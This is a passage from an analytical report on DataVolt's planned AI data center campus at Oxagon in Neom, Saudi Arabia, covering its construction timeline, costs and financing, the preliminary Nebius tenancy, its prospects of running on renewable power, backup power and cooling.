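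These cases show that 13 months is possible, at least for the first halls. But they were exceptional projects, whose builders knew who would use the computers and could draw on a large American construction industry. DataVolt's only announced outside tenant has signed a preliminary agreement, and the Oxagon site is in one of the emptier parts of Saudi Arabia.

The Riyadh data center that Sterling and Wilson is helping to build is a more ordinary comparison. Its first phase has an IT load of 16.2 MW and a construction period of 16 months, according to MEED. At Oxagon, DataVolt wants to build about six times as much in 13 months. Construction time doesn't have to grow in proportion to size, because a contractor with enough workers can put up several identical halls at once. Still, if a small data center in the capital takes 16 months, the Oxagon schedule leaves very little room for anything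 to go wrong.

MCIT advertises a time to market of 10 to 24 months for AI data centers in the kingdom, and Nanda's target falls toward the low end of that range. But with a full-scale grid connection, the ministry promises only "less than 27-30 months". That period would end between November 2028 and February 2029 if counted from the end of August 2026, or by August 2027 if counted from the signing in February 2025. The opening date therefore depends heavily on when work on the site's power supply began, which neither Neom nor DataVolt has disclosed. Because the ministry is trying to attract investors, its figures are more likely to be optimistic than cautious.

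The grid connection delays a large data center more often than the building does, because the grid operator has to study how the new load would affect the network and then build lines and a substation. Al-Kinani names grid connections, high-voltage substations and large-scale battery storage as key challenges for Saudi AI campuses. Neom may be responsible for some of this work at Oxagon as part of the "infrastructure support" it promised.

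Transformers are a related problem because manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. With a two-year wait, a transformer ordered on the day DataVolt announced construction would arrive at the end of August 2028. Neom's date would still be achievable, but Nanda's would have passed almost eleven months earlier.

Cooling can cause delays because the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers have to suit the chips they cool. A developer may have to redesign part of the system if it finds its tenants late or if they change their choice of chips. The LG memorandum suggests that DataVolt was at least looking for a supplier a year before construction began.

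The last step is commissioning, in which engineers test each machine, then each system and finally the whole building. They use electric heaters to imitate the computers and cut the power to see whether the backup takes over. This can easily take a few months on a large site. If it takes three at Oxagon, DataVolt would have to install everything by early July 2027, about ten months after the groundbreaking.

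DataVolt can probably manage that only if it or Neom ordered the items that take longest to deliver well before August 2026. Developers routinely order such items early. But DataVolt had not yet closed its financing in September, so it would have had to pay any deposits with its owners' money or a temporary loan. That is plausible because two wealthy families back the company, but there is no public record of such orders.

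DataVolt might also start up before the permanent power supply is ready. The ministry offers temporary power so that construction can begin immediately, and DataVolt could run its first halls on generators, as xAI did. This would help Nanda meet the date, but the campus would start out burning gas or diesel, when Neom had hoped to run it entirely on renewable power.

The first one or two halls may open by the end of 2027, but the full 100 MW seems unlikely to be ready by October of that year. A reasonable target for the full capacity is 2028, if the power supply was well advanced before the groundbreaking. Otherwise, the full opening could easily slip into 2029.

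### Evidence from the site

Almost everything known about progress at Oxagon comes from the companies. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a satellite image of the work, a photograph clearly taken at the site or a contractor's filing about it. Martin's article carries a Reuters picture of a data center under construction, but the caption doesn't give its location. Baxtel lists the project as under construction but withholds its location, and its only picture is a rendering of Oxagon and the port. In October, ServerNews quoted a DataVolt representative who cited advanced talks with Nebius as what the company had achieved in the six weeks since construction began.

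This is weak evidence that the work is behind schedule. After three months, a project like this might have little more than leveled ground, trenches and some foundations, and Oxagon is far from most journalists. But "construction is underway" is still the companies' own description, and it could cover anything from a few excavators to a full workforce.

Outsiders could check much of this with free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph most of the world's land about every five days. The images are detailed enough to show large earthworks and, later, the roofs of the halls. Images from the spring of 2027 would be especially useful, because DataVolt would need several large buildings standing and a substation well advanced by then to have much chance of opening that October.

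## What it costs, who pays and who has agreed to buy

DataVolt's $5 billion is probably enough to put up the first phase's buildings, but it would not pay for most of the chips inside them or for the full 1.5 GW campus. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a loan for even the first 100 MW, and the only outside customer to come forward has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of that capacity.

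### What the $5 billion would build

The $5 billion comes to $13.9 million per megawatt for the 360 MW first phase. It would come to $3.3 million per megawatt if it had to cover the whole campus.

The most useful recent figure comes from Martin, who puts the first 100 MW at roughly $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the first phase would cost $3.6 billion and the whole campus about $15 billion. MEED Projects also gives $15 billion in its description of the campus, but it lists the project's net value as $10 billion, or $6.7 million per megawatt, and does not explain the difference.

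The *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* from the property company JLL forecasts an average global construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020. This covers the "shell and core" but not the land or the computers. Liquid cooling, which MEED Projects lists among the plans for Oxagon, adds 10%, according to JLL's *Construction costs are relatively uniform across AMER and EMEA*. That brings the cost to about $12.4 million per megawatt.

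Saudi data center construction prices seem to be close to the average. The consultancy Turner & Townsend put them at $10.80 per watt in 2024, or $10.8 million per megawatt, according to Zawya's *Turner and Townsend report highlights rising data centre construction costs* (2024). Adding the 5% inflation that Gulf Construction gives for Riyadh in 2025 brings the figure to $11.3 million per megawatt.

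| Basis | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| $5 billion over the 1.5 GW campus | $3.3 million |
| MEED Projects' net value over the campus | $6.7 million |
| Martin's figure for the first 100 MW | $10.0 million |
| JLL's global average for 2026 | $11.3 million |
| The same average with liquid cooling | $12.4 million |
| $5 billion over a 360 MW first phase | $13.9 million |
| $5 billion over a 300 MW first phase | $16.7 million |

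By these standards $10 million per megawatt is slightly cheap, especially on a remote coast where the contractor may have to house its own workers. The price may be low because Neom is paying for substations and roads as part of its "infrastructure support", or because the 100 MW includes cooling and other overheads. If the overheads equal a fifth of the IT load, the computers would draw 83 MW, and the cost would be $12 million per megawatt of computing. But $1 billion is a round number, and DataVolt had not named a main contractor when the figure was published, so the final bill could well be higher.

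Adjustments of this kind can't explain a cost of $3.3 million per megawatt, which is less than a third of JLL's average, so the $5 billion can't be the price of the whole campus. At JLL's average, it would build about 440 MW, or 400 MW with liquid cooling. That would cover a first phase of 300 or 360 MW with some money left over.

At a construction cost of $10 million per megawatt, DataVolt would have $1.4 billion of its $5 billion left after building 360 MW. At $12.4 million, it would have about $500 million. The remainder might go toward interest during construction, a reserve for overruns, the batteries and gas turbines that MEED Projects lists as backup, or a small number of chips.

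### The chips cost more than the buildings

JLL estimates that the tenant's "tech fit-out", meaning the computers and the equipment that connects them, costs up to $25 million per megawatt, more than twice the cost of the building.

A data center that Nebius runs in New Jersey, probably for Microsoft, gives a similar result. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the site, which has 50 MW of IT power and Nvidia B300 chips, cost $1.9 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. That is too much for a building alone, so the estimate presumably includes the chips. Subtracting JLL's $11.3 million per megawatt for construction leaves nearly $27 million per megawatt for the equipment.

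Applying both estimates to Oxagon, and taking DataVolt's $10 million per megawatt for the buildings, gives these totals:

| | Buildings | Chips and other equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 MW | $1 billion | $2.5–2.7 billion | $3.5–3.7 billion |
| First phase, 360 MW | $3.6 billion | $9–9.6 billion | $12.6–13.2 billion |
| Campus, 1.5 GW | $15 billion | $37.5–40 billion | $52.5–55 billion |

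These figures are rough. If the 1.5 GW includes overheads, the computers would draw about 1.25 GW and the equipment would cost a sixth less. Nobody knows what chips will cost in the 2030s, when DataVolt would be filling the later phases. The totals also cover only one set of chips, which tenants might want to replace after five or six years, while the buildings could last for decades.

If Howard Wu meant at the signing that DataVolt would also supply the chips, the $5 billion can't cover the whole first phase. Equipping 360 MW would cost around $9 billion, excluding construction. The $1 billion for the first 100 MW almost certainly excludes the chips too. Either the tenants will bring most of the chips, or somebody will have to raise several times the $5 billion Neom announced.

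### How a developer borrows the money

Developers rarely pay for a large data center entirely with their own money. They usually rely on project finance, which is common in the power industry. Nanda helped ACWA Power raise billions of dollars in debt this way and told Martin that DataVolt would use that experience.

The developer sets up a company that owns a single project. Its owners put in part of the cost as equity, and banks lend the rest against the rent that tenants have agreed to pay. If the company stops repaying the loans, the banks can take over the project, but they usually have little or no claim on the owners' other businesses. The banks therefore care a great deal about how long the tenants have committed to stay and whether they can pay.

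To see how this might work at Oxagon, suppose that the owners put in $300 million of the $1 billion and borrow the other $700 million at 8% for 15 years. Repayments would come to about $82 million a year. Banks want a margin for safety, and might ask for yearly income of 1.3 times the repayments after running costs, or $106 million. DataVolt could reach that by letting all 100 MW at a net rent of $1.06 million per megawatt. If it let only half of the space, it would need twice the rent. (These terms are invented, since DataVolt has published none of its own.)

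A strong tenant can help a developer borrow, as the Abilene campus shows. The cloud company Oracle committed to the entire 1.2 GW under a long lease, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The owners then borrowed $2.3 billion for the first two buildings and $7.1 billion for the other six. Together, the loans cover about 63% of the project's $15 billion cost.

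Banks have also lent sums closer to what DataVolt needs, and a $1 billion data center is an ordinary size for this market. In May 2026 the operator Digital Edge and the power producer B.Grimm Power signed an $880 million loan for a 100 MW campus near Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026). Bloomberg's *Digital Edge, B.Grimm Get $880 Million Thailand Data Center Loan* (2026) reported that they had planned to invest about $1 billion in the campus, so lenders are covering almost nine-tenths of the cost unless the budget has since grown. In Texas, the operator DataBank added $650 million to its financing for a 60 MW building, or $10.8 million per megawatt, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Based DataBank Closes $1.45B Financing*.

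DataVolt has already raised $150 million for a 12 MW data center in Tashkent, or $12.5 million per megawatt, according to CairoScene's June 2026 article *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre*. A $700 million loan at Oxagon would be nearly five times as large.

Nanda's experience with power plants is relevant, but data centers are harder to finance. A power plant typically has one buyer, often a state utility, that agrees to buy its electricity for 20 years or more. Data center tenants tend to sign shorter contracts, and many AI cloud companies are only a few years old. If a tenant's contract ends before the loan is repaid, the bank is depending on DataVolt to find another tenant on the Red Sea coast.

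Banks will also check that DataVolt can keep the land for longer than the loan lasts. Its land lease for the Riyadh data center runs for 30 years, according to *DataVolt to start $667m Riyadh data centre construction* (Aguinaldo, 2025). A similar lease at Oxagon would satisfy most lenders, but neither Neom nor DataVolt has published the length of the Oxagon lease.

### Whether the financing has closed

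Nanda told Martin in early September 2026 that DataVolt was close to securing financing for the first data center. Three months later, neither DataVolt nor any lender appears to have announced a financing deal.

The loan talks are probably still going on. A private company can close a loan without announcing it, but developers usually publicize such deals because they reassure tenants and suppliers. "Close" can mean many things in project finance, where lawyers may spend months on the documents after the parties have agreed on the main terms.

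DataVolt may find that its lenders and its customer are each waiting for the other to commit. Banks like to see a firm lease before they lend, while a tenant wants to know before signing that the developer can afford to finish the building. Developers often solve this by preparing both contracts together and making each conditional on the other. Until the contracts are signed, the owners have to pay for construction themselves or take out a short-term loan.

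Lenders had also become warier of AI projects by October, judging by a debt deal for Volta, an unrelated company with a similar name. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, JPMorgan was sounding out lenders in August for a $5 billion package for Volta, whose first building is on a hydro-powered campus in Norway that it leases from a bitcoin miner. When sellers were marketing the debt in mid-October, it carried high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. Such provisions commonly raise the interest, or give lenders other protection, if a credit rating falls or fails to reach an agreed level. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took these terms as a sign of skittish lenders.

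International lenders are unlikely to offer DataVolt better terms than Volta got, because Volta had the AI company Anthropic behind its project and a site in one of the safest countries in the world. DataVolt has a preliminary agreement with a tenant and a site in a region at war. But it needs much less money, and Saudi banks and state funds may accept a lower return to support a national priority. In the example above, raising the interest rate from 8% to 10% would add about $10 million to the yearly repayments. That would reduce the owners' profits but probably wouldn't stop the project if DataVolt had leased out the whole building. DataVolt would have a bigger problem if a lender refused to count a preliminary agreement as income.

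### The agreement with Nebius

Humain and DataVolt announced their agreement with Nebius on 22 October 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026). Nebius would take up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW as an anchor customer, a large early tenant whose commitment helps a developer borrow. ServerNews reports that Nebius plans to install Nvidia systems there.

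Telecompaper calls the deal a "preliminary framework agreement". Such an agreement sets out terms the parties intend to put into a later contract, and either can usually withdraw at little cost. "Up to 50 MW" sets a maximum but no minimum. Arab News overstated the deal when it said Nebius "will off-take" the capacity.

A binding lease would set the amount of power, the rent and the number of years. It would normally require Nebius to pay whether or not it used the space, and to provide a deposit or a guarantee. DataVolt would have to hand over the halls by a certain date or pay compensation. The two companies would also have to agree who pays if electricity prices rise.

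Nebius has signed firmer deals elsewhere. In September 2026 it made a binding agreement with AIB Data Centers for 50 MW, the same amount as at Oxagon, according to dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026). In June it agreed to take space at Kao Data's British campus for ten years (Kao Data, 2026). A Chinese financial news report of 1 December, CFi.CN's *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026), describes a seven-year contract for 134 MW with the Israeli property company Mega Or, with an option for five more years.

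Mega Or expects to finish that capacity in the second quarter of 2028, around when Oxagon's first 100 MW may open. Nebius is therefore willing to commit to buildings well over a year from completion, so the early stage of the work can't fully explain its caution at Oxagon. The parties may have had less time to negotiate, but Nebius probably also wants to see that DataVolt has its financing, that the site will have power on time, and that the United States will license the chips.

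Nebius may also want its own customer first. Equipping 50 MW would cost about $1.3 billion at the rates above, and Nebius often has customers pay part of such costs in advance. About 70% of its deals in the second quarter of 2026 included prepayments that covered 50–60% of the related capital spending, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility*. If Nebius found a customer willing to prepay for computing power from Oxagon, a lease would probably follow quickly.

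The deal matters far more to DataVolt than to Nebius. Singh reported in August, in *Nebius powers past estimates as customers race to secure AI computing power*, that Nebius aims to have contracts for 5 GW of power by the end of 2026. The deal's 50 MW is 1% of that, but half of everything now under construction at Oxagon. Nebius could drop the site without much trouble, which gives it a strong position in negotiating the rent.

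Lenders would also consider whether Nebius could keep paying for the full length of a lease. Singh reports that Nebius's customers had committed to spend more than $40 billion, and that its chief executive said it could sell all of its planned 2027 capacity on current terms. But it spent about $5.7 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter, almost ten times its revenue of $582 million. According to CFi.CN, it has since cut its revenue forecast for the year to $3.1 billion because of delays in bringing capacity online. Nebius is growing fast but depends on continued access to capital, so a bank would give its commitment less weight than one from Microsoft.

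### Why the rent is a small part of $1 billion

Nebius said its AI cloud deals in the second quarter were worth more than $20 million per megawatt a year, Singh reports. If Nebius could charge as much at Oxagon, 50 MW would bring in more than $1 billion a year. DataVolt would probably earn less than a tenth of that revenue in rent on the building, which costs about $1 billion.

Nebius sells the use of working computers, while DataVolt would rent out the space, power and cooling those computers need. At a building cost of $10 million per megawatt, a developer that wanted a yearly net rent of 12% of that cost would charge $1.2 million per megawatt, or $60 million a year for 50 MW. The 12% is an assumption, but even at twice that rate the rent would be only $120 million a year.

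Nebius has much larger costs. Equipment worth $26 million per megawatt, written off over five years, costs about $5.2 million a year before interest. Electricity might add $500,000, assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour and overheads equal to a fifth of the IT load. Nebius also has to pay for staff, software and financing, and it bears the risk that newer chips will make its own less valuable. A large part of the $20 million may still be profit, but Nebius takes much more risk than DataVolt to earn it.

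On these numbers, Nebius would probably care more about the opening date than the rent. A month's delay would cost it over $83 million in sales, more than a full year's rent at $1.2 million per megawatt. DataVolt could therefore charge extra for reliably opening on time, but Nebius would have good reason to demand large penalties for delays.

Nebius alone couldn't support the $700 million loan in the earlier example, because its $60 million a year would fall well short of the $82 million in repayments. With the same safety margin, that income would support a loan of about $395 million, and the owners would have to put in just over $600 million instead of $300 million. To borrow most of the cost, DataVolt needs someone to take the other half of the building, and Humain is the obvious candidate.

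### What Humain might contribute

Humain could invest in the building, rent space in it, buy chips for it or find other tenants. It has not published its share of the cost. When Humain and DataVolt formed their partnership in November 2025, they said Humain would attract large computing customers and DataVolt would design, build and operate the sites, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN and DataVolt join forces to attract large-scale AI workloads*. The Nebius deal fits this arrangement. Arab News describes Nebius as Humain's first customer, so Nebius might pay its rent to Humain, with DataVolt receiving only a share.

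Humain could easily afford part of the building. The PIF originally owned all of Humain, but the state oil company Aramco has now bought 49% in a deal that involved about $2.6 billion in cash contributions during 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Half of the $300 million in equity from the earlier example, or $150 million, would be about 6% of that cash.

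But Humain has many other uses for its money. It now plans 3 GW of data centers by 2030. At DataVolt's cost per megawatt, the buildings alone would cost $30 billion, and the chips would cost at least $75 billion. Humain will need to borrow heavily, or get tenants and partners to pay, almost everywhere it builds.

In November the Saudi state's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million for chips and power connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $293 million of this is for the chips in about 25 MW of data centers, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The chip loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, less than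 half of JLL's upper figure for equipment, so Humain would probably have to find the rest elsewhere.

Neither loan appears to be for Oxagon, but they show that Humain can borrow from the state for chips and a grid connection, which DataVolt's $1 billion may not cover. Infra's earlier framework with Humain allowed for up to $1.2 billion, so more than $500 million may still follow.

Humain might also bring in a second outside tenant. On the day of the Nebius announcement, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that Humain's new plans included 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. The customer is probably not Nebius, which is Dutch. Neither company appears to have linked the American customer to Oxagon, so the two deals together don't show that the first 100 MW there is full.

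If no such tenant appears, Humain could lease the other 50 MW itself. Banks would probably welcome a tenant owned by the PIF and Aramco, and DataVolt could then borrow most of what it needs. But the Saudi state would be landlord, joint developer and tenant, and the loan would be poor evidence that foreign customers want to buy computing power from Oxagon.

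## Whether the campus can run on wind and solar power

When the first 100 MW opens, most of its electricity will probably come from Saudi power plants that burn gas and oil. DataVolt could still match the site's annual electricity use with only about 0.3 GW of wind and solar capacity. Matching the full campus's use would take more than 4 GW, about as much as the hydrogen plant next door has, and nobody has announced that capacity. Running the campus on renewable power in every hour would be even harder than matching its use over a year.

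### How the promise changed

In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt hoped to run the campus entirely on renewable power. Oxagon was more cautious in April, announcing that the data center would "ultimately" use renewable power, mainly from wind and solar plants within Neom, according to MEED's *Oxagon discloses capacity of data centre phase* (2025). That wording allows for other kinds of power at first. In May, Edelman omitted "ultimately" when it pitched the campus to journalists for Neom, describing it as "operating 100% on renewable energy".

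Neom's August 2026 release on the start of construction is much vaguer. It doesn't mention net zero, and it says the facility "is expected to integrate renewable energy sources", which would be true of a data center that got a tenth of its electricity from solar panels.

This may not be a deliberate retreat. The August release is mostly about the first 100 MW, while the 2025 statements describe the finished campus, and neither company has withdrawn the earlier goal. MEED still described the design as net zero when it reported the groundbreaking. But Neom had promoted the project largely as a green one, and it would probably have repeated the claim if a fully renewable supply had been arranged for the first 100 MW.

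### What "renewable" could mean

A developer that calls its data center renewable or net zero could be making any of three claims:

- Hourly supply: wind and solar plants, or batteries that they have charged, provide all the site's power in every hour of the year.
- Annual matching: the developer buys as much renewable power over a year as the site uses, although the site may run on gas at night.
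- Net zero with offsets: the developer buys enough offsets to balance the emissions from its electricity.

A 333 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 30% (its average output as a share of its maximum) would generate about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, as much as the first 100 MW of the data center would use at full load. If DataVolt built one, it could claim to match that annual use with solar power. But at midday the farm would send up to 233 MW to other users, and at night the data center would run on other sources of power from the grid.

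Offsets can be cheap. If the Saudi grid emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a plausible figure for a mix of gas and oil, supplying the first 100 MW would emit about 440,000 tonnes a year. Offsetting all of it at $10 a tonne would cost $4.4 million, a tenth of the electricity bill at $50 per megawatt-hour. Cheap offsets often pay for cuts that would have happened anyway, so a net-zero claim that relies on them is weak evidence that the power is clean.

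Nanda's description fits annual matching best. In an interview with the business magazine EME Outlook, he spoke of a "dedicated renewable energy supply from the grid". Power from different plants mixes on a shared grid, so a dedicated supply would mainly be a contract with particular wind and solar farms. It could be physically dedicated only if Neom ran a separate grid with only renewable plants on it. MEED Projects lists a "dedicated NEOM renewable energy grid" as the main source of power, but gives no details.

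Such contracts are harder to arrange in Saudi Arabia than in the United States or Europe, where technology companies often buy directly from a wind or solar farm. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Middle Eastern rules generally don't permit this, so data center operators have to build plants for their own use or buy from a state-backed supplier. In Saudi Arabia, a single state company runs the tenders for new power plants and signs the contracts with their developers, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026).

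DataVolt may find it easier than most data center developers to get wind and solar power, because Neom has its own utility, Enowa, and DataVolt's owner is a large shareholder in ACWA Power, which builds wind and solar plants. But as of early December 2026, neither Neom nor DataVolt appears to have named a plant that will supply the data center.

### How much wind and solar the campus needs

Running constantly at 1.5 GW, the campus would use 13.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Wind and solar plants reach full output only some of the time, so the campus would need more than 1.5 GW of capacity to match that use. If the plants averaged 35% of their maximum output, it would need about 4.3 GW (1.5 GW divided by 0.35).

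The green hydrogen plant at Oxagon provides a local check on the 35%. The plant will make hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolyzers. It will turn the hydrogen into roughly 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia a year, according to MEED's *Neom Green Hydrogen mulls next phase*. That much ammonia contains about 213,000 tonnes of hydrogen. Modern electrolyzers use some 50–55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so the plant would need 10.7–11.7 TWh of electricity a year to make the hydrogen, and making the ammonia might take another 1 TWh.

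MEED Projects' *NGHC* lists 2.2 GW of solar, measured as the grid receives it, and 1.67 GW of wind to supply this power. At full output all year, these plants would generate 33.9 TWh. The hydrogen plant's needs are about 35–37% of that, so it seems fair to assume that a mix of wind and solar in this area would generate 35% of its maximum output over a year. This is still a design figure, because the hydrogen plant has not yet completed a year of operation.

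| | Electricity per year | Wind and solar needed | With a fifth added for overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 MW | 0.88 TWh | 0.29 GW | 0.34 GW |
| First phase, 360 MW | 3.2 TWh | 1.0 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Campus, 1.5 GW | 13.1 TWh | 4.3 GW | 5.1 GW |

The last column applies if the published sizes cover only the IT load, as MEED Projects indicates for the campus. Engineers measure overheads by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by its IT load, so overheads equal to a fifth of the IT load give a PUE of 1.2. Cooling is usually the largest overhead. Atomarine, a company that designs floating data centers, gives a modeled PUE of about 1.1 with seawater cooling on its website, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*. If DataVolt could match that, the campus would need 4.7 GW of wind and solar instead of 5.1 GW.

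Batteries lose some of the energy that passes through them. If 40% of the supply went through storage with a loss of 15%, the campus would need about 7% more generating capacity. But data centers rarely draw their maximum power all year. At an average load of 80% of the maximum, the 4.3 GW would fall to 3.4 GW.

The wind and solar plants would cost much less than the data centers. MEED Projects values the hydrogen plant's wind, solar and batteries at $2.8 billion, or about $720,000 per megawatt. At that price, plants to power the first 100 MW of the campus would cost about $200 million, and those for the full campus about $3.1 billion, a fifth of the cost of its buildings. Time may be a bigger obstacle. The contract for the hydrogen plant's wind and solar dates from November 2021, and construction took until 2026. A 0.3 GW solar farm would take much less time to build, but work would have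 to start soon to finish by 2028.

### What power Neom has now

Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that Neom's wind and solar assets would power the site. By far the largest of these serve the hydrogen plant, which is owned equally by Neom, ACWA Power and the American company Air Products. In March 2026 the owners' joint company said its wind farm, solar farm and transmission grid were about 95% complete (Bush, 2026). MEED's *Construction completed on $8.5bn Neom hydrogen project* (2026) reported in August that the whole plant had entered commissioning and would start commercial operation in 2027.

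The data center can't count on much of this electricity because the hydrogen plant will need nearly all of it. The plant's owners have already arranged where its output will go. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia gears up to export green hydrogen* quotes an executive who described the project as "anchored in long-term contractual arrangements". Air Products and the Norwegian fertilizer company Yara will market the ammonia, according to Ammonia Energy Association's *NEOM ammonia marketing and distribution agreement finalised* (2026). The wind and solar farms also have what Zawya calls a "dedicated transmission grid", which is 190 km long.

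On a sunny, windy day the farms could produce up to 3.9 GW, while the electrolyzers can take only about 2 GW. If the private grid were connected to Oxagon's, the data center could use part of the surplus. But this power would come when solar power is easiest to get, and the owners have not announced any plan to sell it.

Oxagon has plenty of grid capacity. In August 2026 Enowa opened a substation that raised the electricity available there to 3.15 GW, GDN Online reports. That is about twice what the full campus would use and more than thirty times what the first 100 MW needs. The extra capacity should help the campus open on time, although DataVolt would still need its own lines and transformers. But the substation only passes electricity on, whether renewable or not, and Enowa did not specify which power plants would feed it.

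A new high-voltage direct-current link will carry much of Oxagon's power from Yanbu, more than 650 km to the south. Direct current loses less energy than alternating current over long distances. Hitachi Energy, which is supplying the converter stations, says the link will have a capacity of 3 GW and be commissioned in 2027. Power Technology gives the month as July, at least five months before Neom expects to open the first 100 MW of the data center in 2028. Modern Power Systems describes the link as the first of up to three, with a combined capacity of 9 GW.

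In February 2025, days after the signing, MEES concluded from this arrangement that the data center would at first run on power from plants that burn fuel. The newsletter noted that Neom plans to be fully renewable one day but will initially depend on a national grid that relies on oil and gas. Nothing Neom or DataVolt has announced since gives a reason to doubt that conclusion.

Renewable plants supply only a small part of the national grid's electricity. EME Outlook puts Saudi renewable capacity at 6,551 MW in 2024. Even at a capacity factor of 30%, that would generate about 17 TWh a year, or about 4% of the more than 400 TWh the country produces. Gas provides most of the rest, and oil provides a substantial share.

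The grid is getting cleaner, and the government wants renewables to provide half of the country's power by 2030. Three solar plants with a combined 5,500 MW should start operating in the first half of 2027, according to PIF's *Power purchase agreements signed for major renewables program in Saudi Arabia*. At the same 30% capacity factor, they would generate about 14.5 TWh a year. The full Oxagon campus would use nine-tenths as much, so it could take up most of the electricity added by one of the country's largest solar programs.

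The link to Yanbu could also help DataVolt achieve annual matching. Links of this type can carry power in either direction, so new solar farms at Neom could send surplus power south at midday and the data center could draw on the national grid at night. Annual matching is probably the most DataVolt can achieve for the first 100 MW by 2028.

### Nights, lulls and emergencies

The hydrogen plant can run on an uneven power supply because its electrolyzers can slow down when the wind drops and catch up when it returns. They need about 1.3 GW on average and can draw up to 2 GW. A data center's tenants have little reason to accept such slowdowns. At the $20 million per megawatt a year that Nebius reported for its AI cloud deals, each idle hour would cost more than $2,000 per megawatt in lost sales, while the electricity for that hour might cost $50.

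Running the first 100 MW through a windless 12-hour night would take 1.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage. The hydrogen plant's batteries hold 0.4 GWh. If batteries cost $150 per kilowatt-hour, a cautious assumption given how fast prices have fallen, 1.2 GWh would cost $180 million. That would be a large but possible addition to the cost of a $1 billion building, and wind after dark would reduce the amount of storage needed. The full campus would need 18 GWh for the same windless night.

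Longer gaps are much harder to fill. Dust or cloud can cut solar output for days, and winter days are short. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* examines a 1 GW data center running without a grid and finds that hydrogen stored in underground salt caverns can carry energy from one season to another, which batteries alone can't do economically. Neom has not announced any such cavern for the data center. The hydrogen plant keeps its gas in vessels above ground, where storing a season's worth would be very expensive.

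The backup power that Oxagon described in April 2025 is for emergencies. Batteries would keep the power steady, and gas turbines would take over if the main supply failed, "enabling up to 48 hours of autonomous operation with green hydrogen fuel, if needed". Oxagon also promised Tier 3 reliability, an industry standard under which engineers can take any piece of power or cooling equipment offline without shutting down the computers.

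Running 100 MW for 48 hours takes 4.8 GWh. The first phase would need 17.3 GWh, and the full campus 72 GWh. At $150 per kilowatt-hour, batteries for the first 100 MW alone would cost $720 million, and DataVolt might never use them. Turbines could cover a rare two-day failure far more cheaply, since their fuel can be stored in a tank. But Fortune (2026) reports that many turbines can't respond quickly enough to changes in computing load, which is one reason developers now pair them with batteries.

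Storing enough hydrogen would be a serious undertaking. A workshop presentation published by the US Department of Energy (2022) estimates that backing up 30 MW of IT load for 48 hours takes 100 tonnes. At that rate, 100 MW would need about 330 tonnes, roughly the capacity of NASA's largest liquid hydrogen tank. The hydrogen plant next door, producing 600 tonnes a day, could make this in just over half a day. The full campus would need 5,000 tonnes, or over eight days of the plant's entire output.

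Nanda has called green hydrogen a "secondary power source", which could suggest more regular use. Regular use would be unattractive because so much energy is lost. By the presentation's figures, a kilogram of hydrogen yields about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and making it takes 50 or more. The data center would get back little more than a quarter of the energy, whereas a battery would return most of it.

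Equipment for generating backup power from hydrogen is also at an early stage. H2Tech's *INNIO and Net Zero Innovation Hub deliver world-first 3-MW demonstration* (April 2026) reported what it called the industry's first test of data center backup power on pure hydrogen at the 3 MW scale. The test used gas engines, and 100 MW would require more than thirty units of that size.

If there is no hydrogen, the turbines would almost certainly burn natural gas or a liquid fuel such as diesel. Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* describes a common General Electric model that runs on natural gas, with liquid fuel as a backup. The company has outlined hydrogen options for some configurations. Turbines "capable of green hydrogen operation", as MEED Projects puts it, could therefore run without ever using hydrogen. Diesel would be the simplest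 choice at Oxagon because ships can deliver it to the port. Running the first 100 MW for 48 hours would take about 1.2 million liters.

The choice of backup fuel matters little for the climate if the turbines run for only 48 hours a year. That is about half a percent of the year, so even diesel would add only a few thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 440,000 tonnes a year from running on the national grid. The choice would matter a great deal if DataVolt ran the turbines every night, or used them as the main supply while it waited for a grid connection.

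### Keeping the chips cool

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Each rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe, is planned to use 50 kilowatts and would give off as much heat as 25 electric room heaters. If the coolant warmed by 10°C, removing the heat from one rack would take about 4 cubic meters of air per second or 1.2 liters of water per second, which is why designers of dense data centers prefer liquid cooling.

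In the usual design, pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips. The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, which passes the heat to a second loop of water without mixing the two. The second loop carries the heat out of the building to chillers (large refrigeration machines), cooling towers or the sea. Fans still cool the parts that have no plates.

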